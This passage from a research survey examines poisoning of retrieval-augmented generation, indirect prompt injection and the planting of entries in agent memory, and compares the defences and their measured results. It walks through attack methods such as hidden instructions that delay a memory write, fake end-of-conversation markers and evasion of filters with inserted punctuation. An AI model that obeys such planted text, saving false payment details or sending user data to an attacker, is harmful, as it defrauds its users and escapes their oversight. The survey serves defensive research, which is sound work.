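| Planted passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted answer given | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

When one of five passages was false, the attack still succeeded about half the time. Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. At k = 50 retrieved passages, with five planted, about a tenth of the input was hostile, and the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. It worked less often on an agent that chose its own searches, but still succeeded 52% to 72% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

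Those tests targeted models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a more recent attack that plants a single document per question. It reports the highest success rate in eleven of twelve combinations of benchmark and model, though on samples of the document collections and with models of only 4 to 8 billion parameters. A planted document could change the answer without being at the top of the retrieved list, so checking only the first result would miss some attacks.

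The attack's success also depends on the kind of question. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on six collections. Without a defence, it succeeded on 97% of the chosen questions in HotpotQA, but on 45% in a collection of financial questions and 10% in a collection of arguments. The newest models they used were Llama 4 and Qwen3-32B, so the rates for the strongest models of late 2026 are uncertain.

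### Triggers that fill every place

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that look up records of past tasks and imitate them. The attacker plants a few false records containing a trigger phrase. An optimisation program adjusts the trigger so that any request containing it lands in an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, close to the planted records and far from the genuine ones. Requests without the trigger retrieve genuine records as usual.

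Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among 23,000 for a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 for a question-answering agent and 2 among about 700 for a health-records agent. On average, all the retrieved records were planted ones in 81% of cases. With only one planted record, the retrieval rate was still 62%.

The average end-to-end success rate was 63%, but this measure probably counts many errors that the planted records did not cause. In one test of the question-answering agent, a rival attack filled the retrieved set with planted records in only 1.2% of cases and never produced the targeted action in those cases, yet its end-to-end success rate was still 45%.

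AgentPoison also works only if the user's request contains the trigger. The thief can't make the factory's staff type a strange phrase, so PoisonedRAG, which targets ordinary questions, is closer to the threat from a supplier's PDF.

### Instructions and plain falsehoods

A planted passage can tell the model what to answer, or it can simply state something false. Zou and colleagues found that falsehoods worked better on NQ, with 97% success against 62% for instructions, partly because the retriever returned fewer of the instructions. Jin and colleagues found the opposite on average. However, the defences they tried were much better at stopping instructions:

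| Defence | Success of simple instructions | Success of false statements (PoisonedRAG) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 52.7% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in documents | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| DataSentinel, a detector of injected instructions | 59.3% | 52.0% |
| PromptGuard | 5.0% | 18.5% |

DataSentinel missed 98% of the false-statement documents, which is unsurprising because it looks for commands. PromptGuard has the best figures in the table but flagged 28% of honest documents, far too many for a company to delete.

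A defence that removes commands from a single passage would also leave the false payment rule intact. Comparing passages with one another can instead expose a falsehood without judging its wording, if there is something suitable to compare it with.

### Looking for clusters in the index

An attacker who plants five passages for one question tends to write five similar passages. CleanBase, the defence that Jin and colleagues propose, searches the whole index for such groups before anyone asks a question. It first links each document to the ten documents most similar to it. It then calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities on a sample of these links, and keeps only links above the threshold

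τ = μ + 2.5σ

Finally, it deletes every document in a clique, a group of at least three documents that are all linked to one another.

CleanBase reduced the average success of the PoisonedRAG attack from 52.7% to 8.3%. It did worse against a version in which the attacker optimises each passage for a known retriever, reducing success from 58.3% to 29.5%. CleanBase also flagged about 2% of honest documents on average, which came to some 48,000 on NQ.

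The method assumes that the attacker plants at least three similar documents. With one or two, there is no clique to find, and Jin and colleagues confirm that CleanBase gives no protection. Planting fewer documents weakens the attack somewhat. On the financial questions, it succeeded 29% of the time with two documents and 42% with five. But attacks designed for one document already exist, including *ToxicRAG*. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also uses only one planted text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

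Attackers can also plant several documents that differ from one another. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to write such documents. In Jin and colleagues' own test of CleanBase, an attacker who knew both the retriever and the detector made the planted documents less alike, and CleanBase missed 96% of them. The attack succeeded 37.3% of the time with CleanBase and 38.7% without it, so CleanBase itself gave almost no protection against this attacker. Jin and colleagues count it in the defence's favour that such attacks succeed less often than the original ones, which does put the attacker at a disadvantage.

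A legitimate document can also be the only source of an answer, and deleting it then does more harm than deleting one of many that contain the same answer. Jin and colleagues tested this by taking up to 500 documents per collection that CleanBase, PromptGuard or DataSentinel had wrongly flagged, and having a model write a question from each. Before cleaning, the retriever found the source document for 93.8% of the questions. This fell to 85.0% after cleaning with CleanBase and 10.3% after cleaning with PromptGuard.

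The quality of the answers seemed to suffer less. With CleanBase, the average similarity between the system's answer and a reference answer fell from 83.4% to 82.8%. But this measure can't show that the deletions were harmless, because it was still 73.8% with PromptGuard, which had removed most of the source documents.

In the factory, CleanBase would miss the single false rule. It might also delete a supplier's monthly invoices, which differ only in their dates and amounts and could easily form a clique.

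### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, the model receives all the retrieved passages in one input, so a hostile passage can affect how it uses the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prevent this with RobustRAG, which they describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question once for each passage or small group of passages, with the others left out of the input. The harness then combines the answers and limits how much any one can contribute.

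Multiple-choice questions show how this leads to a guarantee. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages and the attacker controls at most one. The other nine passages produce six votes for answer A, two for answer B and one "I don't know". The attacker can add one vote to B, which makes three, so A wins whatever the hostile passage contains. In general, if the attacker controls at most k′ passages and the honest votes for the first and second answers are v₁ and v₂, the result is certain when

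v₁ − v₂ > k′

This guarantee is called a certificate. It covers every possible wording of the hostile passage, including wordings that nobody has tried.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards those below a threshold. The model then answers the question again using only the remaining keywords. One hostile passage can raise a keyword's count by only one, so the attacker controls only whether keywords just below the threshold are kept. To certify a question, the algorithm runs the model on every combination of these borderline keywords and records the worst answer. It does not certify questions with more than about fifteen borderline keywords.

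RobustRAG cut attack success from over 90% to about 10% in the main test setting, where one passage in ten was hostile. On RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about recent news, it answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It could guarantee resistance to an attack on 38% of the questions, and it may still resist one on the others.

All this works only if useful benign passages outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues note that otherwise even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone. Irrelevant benign passages don't count, because they produce only "I don't know". AgentPoison breaks the requirement when every retrieved record is planted, because there are then no benign votes. Chen and colleagues make this point about RobustRAG.

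Suppose the factory has just signed up the pump supplier, and only one genuine passage gives its account number. Eight of the ten separate answers are "I don't know", one gives the supplier's account and one gives the thief's. Each account number has a count of one, so any threshold either keeps both or removes both. If both are kept, the model must choose between them without seeing the passages, and if both are removed, the assistant can't answer.

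The majority can also be wrong without any attack. If an established supplier really changes banks, the first notice is one document against years of old invoices, so a vote would reject it for the same reason it rejects the thief's rule.

Isolation also makes it harder to answer questions that depend on several passages. A model that reads the new account number and the phone rule separately can't apply the rule to the number. Larger groups of passages reduce this problem but leave fewer votes. With all ten passages in one group, the method becomes ordinary RAG.

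Later methods compare passages differently. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages whose internal representations in a separate model are far from those of the other passages. It reports low attack success, but its certificate also assumes an honest majority, and the attacker must not have access to the separate model. *PRA-RAG* (2026) calculates a limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined text. It mainly targets false text rather than injected instructions.

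### Weighting by source

Giving trusted sources more influence might settle cases that a simple vote can't. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) does this for web search by treating a page's rank as a sign of its reliability. The method first gets a separate answer from each page, as RobustRAG does. A smaller language model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The algorithm keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and breaks ties in favor of the set with higher-ranked pages.

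This would work for an established supplier. Suppose the assistant retrieves, in order, the false rule, the genuine terms, last year's invoice and an email with no account number. The false rule contradicts the terms and the invoice, which agree with each other. The largest consistent set is therefore the terms, the invoice and the email, which excludes the false rule.

For a new supplier, the invoice would not exist. If an irrelevant passage took its place, two sets of three would tie, one containing the false rule and the other the genuine terms. The algorithm would then choose the false rule because it ranks first.

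Whether search rank can be trusted depends on the system. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent two decades making it hard for spammers to reach the top results. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank or dates, because an attacker can manipulate both. Their caution seems right for a private index, because rank there is usually just the similarity score, which Zou and colleagues raised by copying the question into the planted passage.

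Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a hostile page approaches zero as the number of retrieved pages grows. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and that the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. With eight honest pages, for example, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of pairs of honest pages. With a perfect checker, the method works as long as fewer than half the pages are hostile.

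Jin and colleagues tested the method on NQ, where the attacker planted enough instructions to supply about 95% of the passages an undefended retriever returned. The attack still succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 95% without a defence. This mostly shows how little the method protects once most of the retrieved passages are planted. The method was also slow, taking 163 seconds per question, compared with 8 for ordinary retrieval.

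A harness could instead set weights by author or origin. Shen and colleagues allow for numerical reliability scores, and when the list of documents is long, they draw small samples that favour higher-scoring ones. The factory could give its own payment policy more weight than any supplier's file, which would help the phone rule reach the model. The extra weight would not help the assistant choose between the two account numbers, because the false rule and the genuine terms come from the same PDF and so would have the same weight.

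## Removing instructions from retrieved text

A planted sentence that tells the assistant to save the new account number contradicts nothing in the other documents, so comparing passages would not expose it. A filter that recognises instructions could delete that sentence and leave the genuine terms that the clerk needs. Unlike cleaning markup and unusual characters, this requires the filter to interpret a sentence and estimate what it would make a model do.

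Let x be the retrieved text and q the user's request. The filter produces a cleaned text

x′ = f(x, q)

and the model answers from q and x′. If the filter works, the planted instruction never enters the model's input. Some filters ignore q, which makes them simpler to run but worse at deciding which instructions belong in a document.

### Detection, marking and training

People often confuse sanitisation with three other defences. One is detection, in which the harness rejects a whole text if a detector finds an injection in it. The clerk would then get no answer about delivery times because of one sentence on page nine. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, bank payments and travel bookings and may come across planted instructions. Even when nobody attacked it, GPT-4o completed 7% of its tasks with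 a detector that blocked suspicious text, compared with 69% without the detector.

Marking keeps the whole text but labels it as untrusted. Spotlighting, a method from 2024, inserts marks into retrieved text to separate it from the user's request. Das and colleagues cite its original result, a fall in attack success from over 50% to under 2%. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had much less success on AgentDojo with a simple form of marking that puts delimiters around the text. They tried four attacks for each of the attacker's goals, and at least one worked in 51.5% of cases with delimiters and 54.5% without. The injected instruction is still in the input, so the model may still follow it, as *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out.

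Developers can instead leave the text unchanged and train the model on documents with embedded instructions until it tends to ignore those instructions. This requires access to the model's weights and may make the model less useful. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on thirteen sets of tasks, such as answering questions and summarising reports. SecAlign++, a defence of this type, had an average task score of 58% on clean text, compared with 74% without a defence.

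*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets three aims for sanitisation: remove the injected text, keep the content that the task needs, and add little delay. The first aim is easy to meet alone, since deleting every document would stop every attack. In PIArena, a detector called Attention Tracker let through about 1% of adaptive attacks, but it rejected so much harmless text that the average task score fell to 15%.

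### Filters that examine only the text

PISanitizer uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how strongly each token of the input affects the token it is producing. The method deliberately gets a small model to obey the text, then checks which words it was obeying:

1. The harness gives the text to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with a request to do whatever the text says.
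2. The model produces a single token, and the harness reads the attention weight between that token and each token of the text.
3. For each token k, the program averages the weights over the H attention heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average: s_k = max_l (1/H) Σ_h a_k^{lh}.
4. It smooths these scores along the text, finds the peaks and merges peaks that are close together.
5. It deletes the words around the highest group of peaks if their top score exceeds 0.01, then repeats the whole procedure up to four more times.

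The maximum in step 3 matters because only some layers respond to instructions. Suppose one of 32 layers gives a token an average weight of 0.032 and the others give it almost nothing. The average over all layers would be 0.001, well below the threshold, but the maximum is 0.032.

An attacker who words an instruction more forcefully also makes it easier for the method to find, because the instruction should attract more of the model's attention. Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on documents of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. An attack that combined several known tricks succeeded between 27% and 97% of the time without a defence, depending on the task, and at most 1% of the time with PISanitizer. The filter removed less than one token on average from clean documents, and task scores on those documents did not change. It took about 1.8 seconds per document.

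CommandSans applies a broader rule, that data should contain no instructions to an AI system, so the filter doesn't have to distinguish hostile instructions from harmless ones. A small classifier flags each token that belongs to such an instruction, and the harness deletes the flagged tokens. Das and colleagues trained the classifier on 4,000 ordinary examples in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions addressed to AI but not those addressed to people. They chose a classifier that cannot follow instructions, so that an attacker could not command it to let a text through.

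A second version, trained on further examples that included attacks, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 34.7% to 3.5% with GPT-4o. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed more of the 97 tasks with the filter than without it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed four fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro five fewer, but differences that small could be chance. The first version did better on BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables, news and code. It cut attack success from 57.1% to 13.8%, while the second version cut it to 26.5%. Neither version helped much with questions about code, because the filter deleted the planted instruction but left the malicious code that came with it.

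Zhong and colleagues combine the two approaches in Rennervate, which trains a token classifier on attention weights. Rennervate takes these weights from the model that will answer the user, so it doesn't work with a model available only through an API. PISanitizer can clean text for such a model because it uses a separate model to do the cleaning.

### Filters that also use the request

Documents can contain legitimate instructions, which a filter should leave alone. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, give the example of an email with a to-do list for the week. They trained a language model, DataFilter, on pairs of texts, one with a planted instruction and the other with that instruction removed. DataFilter receives the user's request along with the retrieved text and outputs the text without the parts it treats as injected.

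Across several benchmarks, DataFilter cut the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, while usefulness fell by about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues didn't test it against attacks that use a computer search to optimise the wording. DataFilter did badly on long documents, which it wasn't designed for. In the PISanitizer tests, a model without a defence always identified which of thirty paragraphs matched a summary. The score fell to 33% after DataFilter had processed the same text, even though the text contained no injected instructions.

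PromptArmor needs no training. The harness prompts an ordinary language model to check whether the text contains an injection and, if so, to copy it out. The copy may differ slightly from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the harness searches for the same words in the same order with any characters between them, then deletes the match.

With GPT-4.1 as the guard, PromptArmor reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 54.5% to zero and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean texts. The unprotected agent also ran on GPT-4.1, so a model that often follows injected instructions can still be good at spotting them when that is its only task. With the older GPT-3.5 as the guard, however, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time and the filter wrongly flagged 11% of clean texts.

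SONAR, the method in Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, compares each sentence with the request. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. For the request q and the sentence s_i, SONAR calculates

a_i = p_support(q, s_i) − p_contradict(q, s_i)

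c_i = p_contradict(s_i, q)

It then converts each score to z, the number of standard deviations above the average for that text, and adds them:

suspicion_i = z(c_i) + z(−a_i)

Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of five sentences. Four genuine sentences have a = 0 and c = 0.02, and the planted instruction has a = −0.5 and c = 0.42. The planted sentence is two standard deviations from the average on both measures, so its suspicion is 4, while each of the others has a suspicion of −1. SONAR selects sentences whose suspicion is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Here the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so the threshold is 3 and SONAR selects only the planted sentence.

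SONAR also selects sentences that read like commands. It deletes the selected sentences, along with neighbouring ones that fit the request poorly or are closely connected to a selected sentence. When Datta and colleagues had SONAR delete only the selected sentences, the success rate of one common attack rose from 1.4% to 25.5% because parts of the injection survived.

On BIPIA, SONAR cut attack success from 32.5% to 2% for emails and from 83% to 15% for code. If no sentence stands out, SONAR still deletes the most suspicious one, even from a harmless text. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of everyday requests, this reduced the average task score on clean text by 4.3 points. Those texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, so the result is a poor guide to how SONAR would affect a long contract. In a text of three sentences or fewer, no score can be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so SONAR has to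 rely on its test for commands or on that automatic deletion.

### What adaptive attacks did to these filters

Most results so far come from the filters' own developers, who tested them against known attacks. For PIArena, Geng and colleagues built an attack that adjusts to each defence. A small language model rewrites the planted instruction in ten styles, such as a note from a document's author, and tries each version against the filter. It then makes the instruction subtler if the filter catches it, or more forceful if it gets through but the answering model ignores it.

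These are averages over the thirteen sets of tasks:

| Defence | Task score on clean text | Success of combined known tricks | Success of plain instruction | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| SecAlign++ (training) | 58% | 7% | 4% | 21% |

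In PISanitizer's original evaluation, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 4% of the time. Some repeated the injected instruction or padded it with filler, and others used a computer search to lower the attention it received. The later attack did far better by rewriting the instruction as plausible text. Several researchers worked on both PISanitizer and PIArena, so the difference isn't due to rivals setting up the filter badly.

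*PISmith* (2026) trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and its seven targets include DataFilter and PromptArmor. The attack requires many attempts with feedback. The thief can't get this feedback from the factory's assistant, but could practise on a copy of the same product. The attacking model had only four billion parameters, so the cost would be small. The answering model was equally small, and a stronger one might resist more of the instructions that get past a filter.

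PIArena did not include CommandSans or SONAR. Das and colleagues invited expert attackers to try to bypass CommandSans on an email agent. The attackers had the source code but not the classifier's weights, and they could see which words the filter had removed. Their success rate was 2.8%, compared with 34.4% without the filter. Most of the successful attempts put hyphens or other punctuation inside key words. Retraining with randomly inserted characters lowered the rate to 1.7%.

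Datta and colleagues tested SONAR by using a computer search to find endings for a planted sentence that made it seem to contradict the request less. The attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. But the search targeted only one of SONAR's signals, and PISanitizer's history is a reason to withhold judgment until people who didn't build the filter have attacked it.

The filters can also disrupt an agent's work more than they disrupt question answering and summarising. In PIArena's results on AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, GPT-4o completed 56% of tasks without a defence, 43% with PISanitizer, 25% with DataFilter and 6% with PromptArmor. On AgentDojo, however, DataFilter and PISanitizer raised the share of completed tasks, so a company would need to test a filter on its own work.

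### Manuals, quotations and split instructions

A pump manual consists largely of legitimate instructions, such as "Close the valve before opening the housing." CommandSans should keep these because they address a person. One of its training examples is an email that asks a man to pay money into the sender's account and tells his email assistant to forward bank statements. The labels mark only the instruction to the assistant. Keeping the payment request is a mistake if the sender is a thief rather than a real supplier.

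PISanitizer does not distinguish between instructions to people and instructions to machines. On AgentDojo without any attack, it reduced the share of completed tasks from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues found that eleven of the thirteen tasks it disrupted depended on an instruction in a document, such as a request to send a bank transfer. They suggest keeping such instructions but requiring a person to confirm any payment.

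Filters that take the user's request into account can keep a manual's steps when someone asks how to service a pump. *No More, No Less* (2026) reproduces a guard prompt for removing injections unrelated to the user's task. This rule fails when the attacker's aim resembles the user's. If a user asks how to pay a supplier, an injected instruction to use a different account is closely related to the task.

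Specialist language may cause further mistakes. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesizes that a general tagger such as CommandSans could misread the "shall" of a contract or a phrase such as "management directs" in a financial report as instructions. Some files also contain legitimate instructions to an AI system. For example, programmers write rules for coding agents in AGENTS.md, and CommandSans would delete most of that file's content if the harness filtered it.

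A similar difficulty arises when the factory's IT manager asks for a summary of the attacks quoted in a security report. CommandSans looks for instructions to AI without considering the manager's request, so it would probably remove the quotations. A guard that received the request could in principle recognise them as evidence, but it could also accept a real injection that an attacker had formatted as a quotation. A harness could reduce the harm from mistaken deletions by leaving a visible note where it deleted text and keeping the original for a person to read.

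An attacker may also split an instruction between passages. One passage could define a term, and another could contain a sentence that reads as an instruction only with that definition. A filter that processes each passage separately would detect nothing wrong in either. Datta and colleagues tested a related attack that scattered fragments of an instruction among relevant sentences in a single text. It succeeded in less than 1% of cases, but the average task score fell to between 67% and 69%, partly because the added sentences disrupted the text. This doesn't show how SONAR would handle fragments in separate passages. Running the filter on all the retrieved passages together would at least give it both parts.

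### A false fact with no instruction in it

Geng and colleagues also tested the filters in PIArena on false statements that, like the payment rule, contain no instruction to the assistant. The attack, which used PoisonedRAG's method, succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, 67% with PISanitizer, 78% with DataFilter and 82% with PromptArmor.

There is a general argument that no filter can settle such cases from the text alone:

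1. A filter of this kind receives only the text and the user's request.
2. The same text and request can occur in two situations, one in which the statement is true and one in which it is false. A supplier that has really changed banks might send a notice identical to the thief's.
3. Given the same input, a filter has no basis for treating the two situations differently.
4. If it keeps the statement, it lets the false notice through. If it deletes the statement, it removes the true one.

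The filter will therefore make a mistake in one of the two situations. A better model cannot avoid this, because its input lacks the information it needs.

Many false documents differ from genuine ones in ways that provide clues, such as an unusual bank or a sudden change to the approval rules. A good filter could use these clues to estimate the probability that a notice is false, then choose the action with the lower expected cost. Suppose the probability is 1%, a payment to the thief would cost €15,000, and deleting a genuine notice would cost €50 in extra work. Keeping the notice has an expected cost of €150, while deleting it has an expected cost of €49.50. Deletion is cheaper even though it will be wrong 99 times out of 100. This can be a sensible policy, but it doesn't identify the false notice, and an attacker can remove most of the clues by closely copying a genuine notice.

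Das and colleagues offer a better reply, arguing that an attacker who can't use instructions has far fewer options. In their study, only one of 360 attempts succeeded by rewording the instruction, in that case as a compliance rule from a third party. On this view, a filter is worth having even if it misses false facts, because it forces attackers to rely on a much weaker method.

This reply is persuasive for stolen data and unrequested actions, but weak for the false payment rule. The attackers in that study had to make an agent send an email nobody had requested, which is hard to do without an instruction. The thief only has to change the destination of a payment the factory already intends to make. To catch the rule, the harness needs information from outside the text, such as a reliable record of who sent it. Otherwise, somebody has to phone the supplier.

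### When to run the filter

A harness can sanitise a document before indexing it. It then processes each document only once, with no user waiting, so it can use a slow method. But DataFilter, PromptArmor and SONAR would lack the user's request, which helps them identify what to remove. A sentence that looks out of place in a general summary may later be the answer to a user's question. If the harness discards the original, it can't recover text deleted by mistake, even with a better filter.

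A filter that sanitises text after retrieval can use the question and examine the chosen passages together. Improvements to the filter also take effect immediately, without the index being rebuilt. However, sanitising at this stage adds a delay to every question. On texts that averaged fewer than ten sentences, Datta and colleagues measured average delays of 0.04 to 0.33 seconds for SONAR, 0.13 to 0.35 for PromptArmor with a small guard model, and 0.54 to 0.67 for DataFilter. These delays are short compared with the several seconds many models take to answer, but an agent that reads fifty files for one task would incur the delay fifty times.

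Instructions need to be removed from text that may become a memory before a model summarises it. A summary can turn "save this account number" into "the supplier's account number is...", which no longer contains an instruction for a filter to find. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar process, in which a model writes questions and answers about a document to train another model. When the document contained an instruction-like passage, such as a policy notice or a template for refusing requests, the model writing the answers complied with it 88% of the time on average.

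A simple filter based on keywords and text patterns, applied before the model read the passage, reduced this to 13% and kept nearly all the clean text. These passages were easier to filter than those of an attacker trying to evade detection would be, because nobody had worded them to avoid the filter's keyword list.

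## How the content of a file gets written into memory

When the clerk asks about delivery times, the supplier's PDF is in the model's input for that session only. The false payment rule reaches later sessions if the agent writes it to memory. Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, which differ in what triggers the write and what determines the wording of the entry. An instruction dictates the entry in one channel, while the model works out what to store in the other three. All four share a weakness, which is that once the model decides to store an entry, the agent typically stores it without any check.

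### Instructions to save something

When a user types "remember that I work part-time", the agent saves that to memory. A sentence in a file can cause the agent to save something in the same way, because the model can't reliably tell the user's instructions from those in a document.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in May 2024, soon after ChatGPT gained its memory, that outside content could write to it. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes. When a chat referred to a Google Doc containing a list of instructions, ChatGPT turned each bullet point into a memory. An uploaded image also worked. With web pages, ChatGPT at first refused to call its memory tool, but it sometimes complied when the page asked for a picture and a memory together. Rehberger concluded that the protection lay in the model's behaviour, since a rule in the harness against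 using tools after reading outside content would have blocked both requests. A single injection could add dozens of memories or delete them all. ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated", so an attentive user could have noticed the change.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger then planted a memory that made ChatGPT send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI blocked that way of sending data in September 2024, but websites and documents could still write memories, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A year later, the security company Tenable found another way to plant memories in ChatGPT, through text such as comments on news sites. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* listed the problem as unpatched.

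Google had given Gemini more protection, so it generally did not call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how Rehberger got around this by delaying the write until the user's next message. He reported the problem to Google in December 2024. In his example, the user uploaded a document about Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden instructions made Gemini end the summary with a request to save certain facts if the user replied "yes", followed by an offer to tell the user more. When the user accepted, Gemini treated the save as something the user wanted and recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

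The supplier's PDF could exploit the clerk in the same way. The assistant might answer the question about delivery times and then offer to list the supplier's holiday closures. If the clerk said "yes", the assistant would save the thief's account number to memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of such attacks as low. Rehberger's demonstrations show that the attacks worked on the products of the time, but not how often they worked.

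### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses already try to write to the memory of people's assistants, although the cases Microsoft (2026) documented in February used links rather than files. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled message that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. One link asked the assistant to read a security vendor's PDF, but the instruction to remember the vendor was in the link itself.

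Because such an instruction arrives in the user's own message, a defence that treats only files as untrusted would let it through. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can add text to the user's message, so their measurements don't cover this case.

Microsoft counted attempts and reports that their success varied between assistants and over time. Several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. Microsoft lists instructions hidden in documents and emails as a separate route. Still, the cases show that people other than criminals have a motive to make such attempts. Free tools generate these buttons for any website, and a company willing to use them could put the same sentence in a brochure.

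### Standing rules about what to save

Many agents save information to memory without being asked. The system prompt contains a retention policy, and the model checks whatever it reads during a task against that policy. Any of that content can therefore trigger a write, and the model determines what the entry contains.

The policies that tell an agent what to save are often vague. The prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, told the model to save relevant or important information. HERMES, another open-source agent, saves facts about its environment, conventions and completed work, according to its developer's documentation (Nous Research, *Persistent Memory*). A supplier's new account number is important information on almost any reading, and a threshold for second approvals is a convention. A thief who plants either one in a file therefore doesn't need to add an instruction to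 save it.

A narrower policy on what an agent saves makes it harder for a file's content to enter memory. Anthropic says the notes Claude Code writes for itself are based on the user's corrections and preferences, so they should exclude a supplier's bank details. But a file can make claims about the user. Dash and colleagues give the example of an email stating that the user wants all authentication steps skipped for faster access. The model may mistake this for a preference the user stated.

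A file can also contain a forged record of a past task, such as paying an invoice to the new account. An agent that stores records of its past work may save the forged one as its own experience. Rehberger's attacks all relied on instructions, so the evidence that forged records can enter memory this way comes from laboratory tests.

### Summaries of long sessions

Compaction replaces a long history with a summary. The harness starts it when the input is nearly full or the session ends, and parts of the summary may go into long-term memory. The summary's wording depends on the developer's summarising prompt and the model that follows it.

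Dash and colleagues found that summarisation prompts typically don't instruct the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. A summariser also tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can make a false claim seem important by repeating it in different wordings. The attacker can also partly control when the summary happens, because a long enough document fills the input and triggers the summary while the false claim is still there.

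In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on an AI agent's conversation summary in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. The victim uses a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI agents. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and Bedrock loads the summary into the instructions for later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year. The default summarising prompt included the line "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation".

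The attacker persuaded the user to give the assistant a link to a page about national parks. Hidden text on the page imitated the marker that ends the conversation in the summarising prompt, so the text after the fake marker looked like part of the developer's instructions. The assistant's visible answer was normal because the hidden text was aimed at the summariser. The summariser stored the attacker's instructions under an invented topic. When the user came back days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to the attacker.

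Unit 42 delivered its attack through a web page but lists documents as another possible route. It tested with Bedrock's optional protections off. Amazon replied that turning on its prompt-attack filter would be effective, and Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can mitigate this attack, though it reports no test with them on. Such a filter would have much less to detect in the false payment rule, which a summariser might keep as a detail of the conversation.

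Some agents combine compaction with a retention policy. In OpenClaw, the harness first prompts the agent, without showing the user, to store anything important from the conversation, and only then makes the summary. A document long enough to trigger compaction would therefore also prompt the agent to look for things to save.

### Turning a finished task into a skill

The fourth channel creates procedural memory. When an agent notices that it has completed a new kind of task, recovered from an error or received a correction, it may save the steps as a reusable skill. The agent itself judges whether the work is worth keeping and what the steps were. Dash and colleagues classify a user's request for a skill as an explicit instruction instead.

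Suppose the clerk later asks the assistant to pay a pump invoice according to the supplier's terms. The assistant follows page nine, pays the new account without a second approval and receives no error message. It might then save a skill called "pay pump invoices" that leaves out the approval. Dash and colleagues found that HERMES wrote skills to procedural memory without inspecting their content, so it did not distinguish steps the agent had worked out from steps that came from the PDF.

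After a turn, a background review in HERMES may also save a memory or update a skill, by default without waiting for the user's approval. Dash and colleagues argue that this review reinforces a poisoned skill, because each run without an error makes the steps look correct and later revisions build on them. Their argument follows from the design, but they tested only the creation of a skill and one later session. How far a poisoned skill grows over many revisions remains unmeasured.

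### How often a planted text reached memory

To measure the write channels, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks on OpenClaw and HERMES. In each case, an agent receives a task involving outside material, such as a file, email or calendar, that contains planted text. When the session ends, a separate language model checks whether any stored entry has the meaning the attacker intended, regardless of wording. They call the share of cases where one does the attack success rate, though it measures only whether the entry was stored.

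The benchmark has six classes of attack:

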